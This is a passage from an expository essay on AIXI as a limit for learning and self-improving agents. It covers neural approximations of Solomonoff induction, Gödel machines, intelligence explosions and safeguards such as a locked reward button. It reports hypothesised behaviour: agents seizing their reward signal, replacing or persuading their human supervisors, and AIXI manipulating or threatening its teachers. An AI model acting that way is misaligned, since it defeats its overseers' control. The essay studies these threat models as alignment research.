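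The theorem doesn't apply to these runs either. They used 9 or 13 levels, while the theorem requires at least 10 even for ε = 1, and far more for any useful margin. They also set N equal to H, without the extra mixtures the proof requires. Nothing ensures that a suffix tree can represent how the agent's returns depend on its own changing behaviour.

### Training neural networks on random programs

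Neural networks can also approximate the prediction half of AIXI. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. They used log loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next.

The three programs used earlier to illustrate Solomonoff's prior show why this should work. Programs A, B and C print 000000…, 010101… and 011011…, and have weights in the ratio 8 : 4 : 1. Suppose a trainer repeatedly draws one of them with these odds and trains the network on its output. Among the sequences that begin with 01, four in five come from B and continue with 0. To minimise its average loss, the network must predict 0 after 01 with probability 4/5, which is the Bayesian mixture's prediction, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. If the sequences come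 instead from random programs for a universal machine, the ideal result of this training is Solomonoff's predictor.

Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit the programs in their experiment. They used a language with seven instructions, ran each program for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. If a program stopped early, they calculated the loss only up to that point, so the target was the rescaled version of Solomonoff's prior. They also sampled instructions unevenly, which produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs. They proved that such sampling keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, because it is equivalent to choosing a different reference machine.

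They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on about 64 million sequences. The types included Transformers, the design behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. Besides the random programs, they used data from random suffix trees, for which CTW is exactly optimal, and from 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

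The suffix-tree data provide the clearest evidence, because the ideal answer is known. The largest Transformers and LSTMs matched CTW's performance on sequences of the training length, and in the paper's example, the Transformer's predictions were nearly identical to CTW's. On sequences four times as long, LSTMs performed best and Transformers failed.

The ideal predictor for random programs is uncomputable, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. If a program with prior probability 2⁻³⁰ produced the output, the ideal predictor loses at most 30 bits in total. All the networks had losses below this bound without seeing the programs, and larger networks did better. But the bound counts only one program for each output, while the ideal predictor adds up the probabilities of all the programs that produce it, so a loss below the bound doesn't show how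 close a network is to the ideal. Networks trained on random programs also did better than chance on the other data, although the gain in accuracy was small for Transformers on the algorithmic tasks.

Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor. The networks also do not choose actions, so the experiments do not test the planning half of AIXI.

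### Do large language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

In the same paper, Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that the ability of large language models to learn new tasks from a few examples in their input may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) extends this into a general argument that training on text from many sources resembles training on many programs, so the network should learn to infer which source it is reading and to average over the possibilities.

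*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the claim that good prediction shows a model is approximating Solomonoff induction. A low loss shows that a model has captured regularities in its data, but not that it weights programs by 2 to the power of minus their length. Ordinary compression software also favours simple strings, yet it detects no pattern in the digits of π, which a short program can print. A network might still learn some algorithms, and the experiments on random programs suggest that it can. How far such learning carries over to new kinds of data is uncertain. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, found that even small Transformers could do well on several types of data they had trained on, but generally transferred poorly to other types.

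Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, however much it is trained. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces this limit to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's criticism of Carnap. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a stronger conclusion by Tom Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. The practical question is therefore which environments an approximation succeeds in.

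Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, give a quantitative answer. Suppose that a network's expected log loss, added up over the whole sequence, is at most η bits above that of the ideal mixture. In an environment with prior weight w, its total expected squared error is then at most about

1.1 · [ log₂(1/w) + η/w ]

The ideal predictor's bound has only the logarithm. For η = 0.01 bits, the two compare as follows.

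| Prior weight w | Ideal predictor's bound | Approximate predictor's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵ | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 6.9 | 22 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 13.9 | about 11,500 |

Li and Teng proved that the term η/w is unavoidable in the worst case. For example, suppose an environment's output begins with a string that has a probability of only 2⁻²⁰ under the mixture. Replacing the network's next 10,000 predictions after this string with coin flips raises the average loss by less than 0.01 bits, because the string almost never occurs in training. But the string always occurs in that environment, so the network makes 10,000 bad predictions in a row there.

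The average extra squared error over all environments, weighted by their prior, is however at most 0.69 · η, or about 0.007 here. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on a broad test and still fail badly in a rare environment. The choice of reference machine also matters more for an approximate predictor than for the ideal one. A 20-bit difference between machines adds only about 14 to the ideal predictor's error bound, but it can multiply η by up to 4²⁰, about a trillion, in Li and Teng's bound on an approximate predictor's average error.

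Their analysis also suggests a way to reduce the extra error on an important but rare family of tasks. If a trainer devotes a share λ of the training data to that family, the term η/w becomes η/λ, up to a constant factor. With a tenth of the data, the extra error is on the order of 0.1, however rare the family was before, provided the network still comes within η of the ideal predictor for the new mix of data.

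## AIXI as the limiting case for self-improving agents, 2003 to 2026

The computable agents that researchers have built since 2009 fall far short of AIXI. Other writers use AIXI as a limit and have little interest in approximating it. Many of them write about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own program, then uses the better program to find further improvements. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) predicts that almost any general AI will have self-improvement as a goal, because it helps with nearly every other goal. The review also reports Toby Walsh's reasons for doubting that the process would run away, including the possibility that intelligence has an upper bound.

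AIXI can be the limiting case, or the worst case, in two senses. First, it may be a ceiling on capability, so that no agent can outperform it, however often that agent rewrites itself. This follows from AIXI's definition in a few lines. Second, it may be the most capable optimiser that a safety argument has to allow for, so that a safeguard that works against AIXI should also work against anything weaker. This is an inference, and it holds for some safeguards but not others.

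### No rewriting beats AIXI on average

Suppose an agent has complete freedom to change itself. It starts with a program p₁. In each cycle t, the current program pₜ reads the history and outputs an action and the program for the next cycle, pₜ₊₁, which may have nothing in common with pₜ.

Running p₁ on the first part of a history produces p₂, running p₂ produces p₃, and so on up to the program that picks the next action. The starting program and the history therefore determine every action, so the agent's whole career, with all its rewrites, is a single policy π. AIXI has the highest value in the mixture of all policies, computable or not, and therefore

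V_ξ(π) ≤ V_ξ(AIXI)

If the programs toss coins, the agent follows one of several policies at random. Its value is then an average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest. The inequality also covers a team of agents that pool their observations and act together, because the team maps a joint history to a joint action. Hutter wrote in his 2012 review that AIXI could be called the most intelligent agent for this reason.

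The example with the safe action S and the risky action R shows how the limit works. The agent has five steps, and S gives a reward of 0.5. There is a 0.8 probability that R always gives 0 and a 0.2 probability that it always gives 1.

| First program | Rewrite | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Always play R | none | 1.0 |
| Always play S | none | 2.5 |
| Always play S | after three steps, becomes a program that tries R and keeps the better action | 2.3 |
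| Always play S | after one step, becomes the same program | 2.5 |
| Always play R | after one step, becomes "always play S" if R paid 0 | 2.6 |

The last agent gets as much reward as AIXI, which takes the same actions without changing its program. No other way of rewriting its program can raise the average above 2.6.

### Where the derivation stops

The ceiling applies to an average over environments, so it barely restricts an agent's performance in any one of them. In the example, an agent that always plays S earns 2.5 in environment 1, where AIXI earns 2. With larger classes of environments, the ceiling restricts performance in a single environment far less. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the shortest description of our world takes 1,000 bits. An agent that collected every reward available in our world, and none in any other environment, would have a value of only about 2^(−1000)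 in the mixture. The theorem therefore allows a machine to outperform AIXI in our world if it starts with the right knowledge.

The weights in the average and the ceiling both depend on the reference machine. The derivation also assumes that the world cannot read or alter the agent's code. Suppose an inspector gives a reward of 1 per cycle to any agent whose program contains no instruction to play R. Two agents that always play S then receive different rewards if only one contains an unused instruction to play R. Reward no longer depends on the policy alone, so the values that the inequality compares are not well defined.

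The derivation also doesn't show how fast an agent would approach the ceiling, or whether it would come near it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that discussions of self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence. An explosion might instead level off far below them, and different explosions might then end at different levels.

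### The Gödel machine

As a limiting case, AIXI does not help an agent decide which rewrites to make to itself. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed that a machine rewrite itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility.

The machine's initial program has two parts. One part interacts with the environment and can be any learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, whatever the designers know about the environment, the goal, and the machine's own initial program. Including the program in its own axioms isn't circular, just as a program can print its own code. The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of this statement, the target theorem:

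utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of carrying on with the present program

When it finds such a proof, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's main theorem implies that taking the first improvement that turns up is not short-sighted, because "carrying on" includes carrying on with the search. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore already counts every better replacement that the searcher would find later. For example, suppose the machine earns 0.5 per cycle, has 900 cycles left, and has found a program that earns 0.6. If its searcher would find a program that earns 0.9 after another 50 cycles, the value of carrying on includes the earnings from that later program.

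| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Switch to the 0.6 program and delete the searcher | 900 × 0.6 = 540 |
| Wait for the 0.9 program | 50 × 0.5 + 850 × 0.9 = 790 |
| Switch to the 0.6 program and keep searching at the same speed | 50 × 0.6 + 850 × 0.9 = 795 |

The target theorem is true only for the replacement that keeps the searcher. If the axioms are consistent, the theorem therefore cannot be proved for the replacement that deletes the searcher.

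Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, and his *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) still presents the machine as mathematically optimal self-improvement. The optimality is relative to the axioms and the initial searcher. The theorem shows that each switch is better than waiting, but not that the machine will ever find a switch worth making or do well compared with a machine that started differently.

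AIXItl could serve as the part of the Gödel machine that interacts with the environment. AIXItl also relies on proofs, but its proof searcher can never change, and it must finish an enormously long set-up phase before it takes any useful action. Schmidhuber imagines an environment where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. If the axioms describe the lever, there is a short proof that the Gödel machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The machine can save this time because its utility function counts the time it spends computing and because its designers supplied the axiom about the lever.

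The machine can apply the same reasoning to its hardware. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with 100 years to live considers spending ten of them building a faster computer. If it receives no reward during those ten years, the new computer must raise its yearly reward by more than a ninth to be worthwhile. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one. This condition makes it a realistic agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues.

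### What proof-based rewriting misses

In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore be unable to make some good rewrites even with unlimited computing, and many more when time and memory are short. Schmidhuber says this should not worry anyone, because people can't do much either if no proof exists that a change is useful.

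That reply understates what people do. Engineers adopt changes because they worked in trials, without proving anything about the future. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probability theory and that utility is an expected value, so evidence from trials can enter a proof. But the axioms then have to specify how trial results bear on later reward, which amounts to choosing a prior. His earlier success-story algorithm avoided this by measuring results and undoing any self-modification that had not led to a lasting acceleration in reward. It does not prove that the surviving changes will keep helping, but it can use improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore.

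The machine faces a further difficulty when its replacement also acts on proofs. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the present machine can't prove, in general, that whatever a successor with the same axioms proves will be true. Schmidhuber answers that the proof of a target theorem covers all the later rewrites that the present rewrite affects. This is correct for any rewrite that has such a proof, but it leaves open how many useful successors have one.

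*Unbounded analysis*, an essay on studying AI by assuming unlimited computing power, describes the tiling agents problem, which is the search for an agent design that can approve successors with the same goals. Letting the agent simulate its successor exactly would avoid the need for proofs, but the agent would then have to be larger than its successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. The essay reports that nobody knew how to build a satisfactory tiling agent even with unlimited proof search.

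### Can something bounded explode?

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) uses simple games to test whether a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion. In a world that consists only of noughts and crosses, perfect play is easy to learn, and nobody can be more intelligent than a perfect player. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but the search it requires is infeasible, so chess programs can keep improving for a long time without reaching the limit.

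Whether such progress looks like an explosion depends on the scale. Let I be a program's skill at chess, with 1 for perfect play. A rise in I from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 looks like levelling off. On the scale 1/(1 − I), the same programs score 10, 100 and 1,000, and the score approaches infinity as play nears perfection. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible for chess. In a society of agents close to AIXI, however, a minute advantage might decide which agents survive.

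Legg-Hutter intelligence has the same problem of scale, because it gives complex environments so little weight. A gain in ability that transformed the world could be too small to change the score's third decimal place, so knowing that a maximum exists gives little idea of how far agents could surpass humans. Hutter doubted that humans were already near the maximum but said he could not rule it out.

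He also separated intelligence from speed. He quotes a popular argument from Yudkowsky that starts with computing speed doubling every two years. If the researchers are programs, the next doubling takes two years of their time but only one year of ours, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The intervals 2, 1, ½, ¼ … add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. Hutter expects physics to prevent this. AIXI's upper limit on intelligence doesn't rule it out, because an agent can run a million times faster and still choose the same actions.

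If a simulated world speeds up together with everyone in it, its inhabitants notice no change. If only an agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation but gets fewer observations per unit of its own time. Hutter suspected that there is a limit to what thought can extract from limited information. AIXI represents that limit, since it takes unlimited time over each percept.

Hutter then imagined a society of programs competing for computing power. He argued that competition would favour more intelligent agents until all of them resembled AIXI as closely as their resources allowed, so AIXI's mathematics might describe such a society. He thought agents weaker than AIXI would probably improve themselves to increase their reward, and that AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers. He also thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward system, since an early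 death would leave it with little total reward. Ring and Orseau's agents, by contrast, do use the delusion box, which doesn't kill them. Hutter's predictions were informal guesses, and the theory could not have settled them in 2012, because a society of AIXIs contains agents that AIXI cannot model.

### Studying agents with unlimited computing

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, hid a person inside. He was right about the Turk, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because one move does not follow necessarily from another, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by searching through all possible continuations. No computer could carry out that search, and a chess program did not defeat the world champion in a match until 1997, but Shannon understood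 what a chess program had to do, which Poe had not.

*Unbounded analysis* argues that someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. In 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave this as a reason for studying problems that would remain even if computing power were unlimited and the goal were simple. AIXI shows how to solve any reinforcement-learning problem in principle, provided that the agent cannot tamper with the source of its reward, so the problems to study are those that remain even for AIXI.

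MIRI's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method does not solve this problem, because each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts percepts, and AIXI never examines the program to see what kind of world it describes. Predicting percepts is enough when the goal is to maximise a score that arrives with them. But to count diamonds, the agent would have to find the carbon atoms in each hypothesis and still recognise them after learning that atoms have parts. Rewarding the agent for each diamond instead would give it a reason to seize control of the reward signal.

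Yudkowsky (2015) made AIXI a central example on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. He claimed that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve any ordinary problem that a human or an intergalactic civilisation could solve. This assumes a sensible reference machine, since a poor choice can give AIXI a dogmatic prior that keeps it from solving even easy problems. *Unbounded analysis* describes AIXI as a turning point because it was the first fully specified design. Critics could therefore point out exactly how its goal differed from what people want, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

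In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals. He cited AIXI as a theoretical superintelligence that could have almost any goal. AIXI's formula supports this claim because it works for any suitable assignment of rewards to percepts, but it does not show which goals are likely in systems that people build.

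Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compared theoretical work on AIXI to early research on spaceflight, which analysed rockets before anyone could launch them. They acknowledged that approximating AIXI might not lead to human-level AI, but saw it as valuable because its complete definition lets researchers derive problems for whole classes of agents in advance. For example, Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that a reward-seeking agent of this type would try to replace the people who reward it with a more reliable mechanism. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also said that such results hold for variants of AIXI that need only finite computing, so infinite computing does not cause the problems.

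### Google DeepMind's upper bound for superintelligence

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, used AIXI to describe the upper limit of AI progress. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, included Hutter and Legg. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. For example, it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. AIXI lies beyond ASI, as an endpoint that real systems can approach but never reach.

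Estimates of what a superintelligence could do usually extrapolate from current systems, and Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence may be very different from any such extrapolation. AIXI instead provides an upper limit, for example on data efficiency, which is how much an agent can learn on average from a given amount of experience. Suppose that one of a million chemical compounds has a useful effect and nothing known favours any of them. An agent that has to test them one at a time needs about half a million tests on average, no matter how it has rewritten itself. At one test a minute, that takes almost a year. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the wait for experiments and manufacturing to slow self-improvement, even when the researchers are very fast programs.

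Brute force would bring a system towards AIXI extremely slowly. By one estimate, effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. AIXItl's time per cycle doubles with each bit added to the maximum length of the programs it considers. If all that growth went into longer programs, it would add about 3.3 bits a year, or about four bytes in a decade. Real progress needs better search methods, and physical limits on computing and energy would constrain a system long before AIXI's theoretical limit did.

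Genewein and colleagues describe three ways AI might improve itself. It can write better code and hardware designs, produce data and tools that its successors learn from, or divide work among specialised agents. They leave open whether these processes would lead to runaway improvement or stall. One possible obstacle is evaluation, because a system that cannot reliably assess whether a change is an improvement may make itself worse. The Gödel machine avoids that risk by changing itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, but they note that it requires complete knowledge of its own workings and is subject to Gödel's limits on what can be proved.

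They acknowledge that AIXI is uncomputable, that it has led to few practical algorithms, and that it does not belong to the class of environments it considers, although the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues address this last problem. They also concede that modern AI has arguably not developed mainly from this theory, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that must be useful in ours.

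This last concession weakens the upper bound considerably. Their definition of superintelligence concerns tasks that matter to people, but AIXI is the upper limit only on the universal average. A system with enough built-in knowledge of our world could exceed AIXI on every one of those tasks and still fall below it on that average. Restricting the average to tasks of human interest would remove the mismatch, but Genewein and colleagues say that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the guarantees. They therefore use the measure as an informal guide, and the bound is best read the same way.

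### Does a safeguard against AIXI hold against weaker agents?

Suppose a supervisor protects a robot's reward button with a random 20-bit code and allows ten guesses. If nothing the robot can observe depends on the code, its chance of guessing correctly is at most 10 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in 105,000. The same limit applies to AIXI, a Gödel machine and any agent that rewrites itself, because no amount of computing can extract information that the agent's history does not contain. An agent with unlimited computing power could, however, break an RSA cipher by factoring its modulus. AIXI therefore helps distinguish safeguards that rely on an agent lacking information from those that rely on it lacking computing power. The bound covers only guesses, though, and a capable agent might persuade the supervisor to reveal the code.

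Flaws in an agent's design can also persist with unlimited computing power. For example, the cleaning robot described by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne cannot find out what its rewards are for by thinking longer about the same observations.

Other safeguards work better against stronger agents. Suppose the button has no lock, but the supervisor ends all rewards ten cycles after the robot first presses it. Cleaning gives a reward of 0.8 per cycle, the pressed button gives 1 per cycle until rewards end, and the robot knows all this. A robot that plans over its remaining 1,000 cycles expects 800 from cleaning and 10 from pressing, so it cleans. A robot that plans only five cycles ahead expects 4 from cleaning and 5 from pressing, so it presses. AIXI with a long lifetime would keep cleaning, while an agent with a short horizon, like MC-AIXI-CTW, could press the button.

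AIXI can also be harmless because of its own defects. In the example with a third environment that punishes the use of R, AIXI with certain weights never plays R, while an agent that acts at random will sooner or later. If R is the dangerous action, AIXI's avoidance of it proves nothing about the other agent. An upper limit on the average reward agents can earn does not limit the harm they can do. Muehlhauser and Hibbard mention a set of trading programs that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a single day in 2012, though the programs were nowhere near the top of a scale of intelligence.

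Some of AIXI's flaws may not affect bounded agents. Christiano's worry about the Solomonoff prior involves programs that simulate whole universes, and an agent that can't run such programs can't take their predictions directly into account. In a discussion of *MIRI's Approach*, a defender of the institute's work suggested that a great deal of computing power might make a problem harder, since an agent that has it will try to extrapolate its model of the world very far into the future. Unlimited computing makes it easier to find a solution that someone has already specified, but it need not make it easier to build a safe agent, because the extra power also gives the agent more ways to go wrong.

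### How much AIXI reveals about trained systems

Critics of this style of analysis say that real AI has come from methods that look nothing like AIXI, so proofs about AIXI have little bearing on it. Current practice gives them a strong case. A large language model is a network whose parameters are fixed after training on enormous amounts of text. It doesn't hold an explicit mixture of programs or search a tree of futures to maximise reward.

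Genewein and colleagues reply in part that people often compare AIXI with a finished language model, when AIXI is a learning algorithm and its counterpart is the procedure that trains the model. A finished model should be compared with AIXI only after AIXI has received the same training data as part of its history. Even then, a specialised system may do better on a particular set of tests, though its advantage should disappear as the tests cover an ever wider range of tasks. They also argue that if training on varied text approximates universal prediction, adding search and planning to the resulting model follows AIXI's design. They say these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

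MIRI defends AIXI as a source of concepts, which does not require real agents to resemble it. It compares the theory to probability theory, which supplied concepts for machine learning and is useful even to people who never run a perfect Bayesian reasoner. The analogy is fair, but probability theory became established by helping people build and analyse working systems. AIXI has so far done much less of this, and its critics can reasonably ask for more examples.

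An argument about AIXI applies to another agent only if that agent shares the properties the argument uses. The limit on guessing a random code requires only that the agent lack information, so it also applies to a language model. The argument that an agent will seize control of its reward requires an agent that plans for reward, which a trained network may not do. An intermediate case is a 2002 experiment, cited by MIRI, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the circuits it found worked as a radio receiver and amplified the signal of a nearby computer. The search had no model of the world and no plan, but it still satisfied the test in a way its designers had not foreseen.
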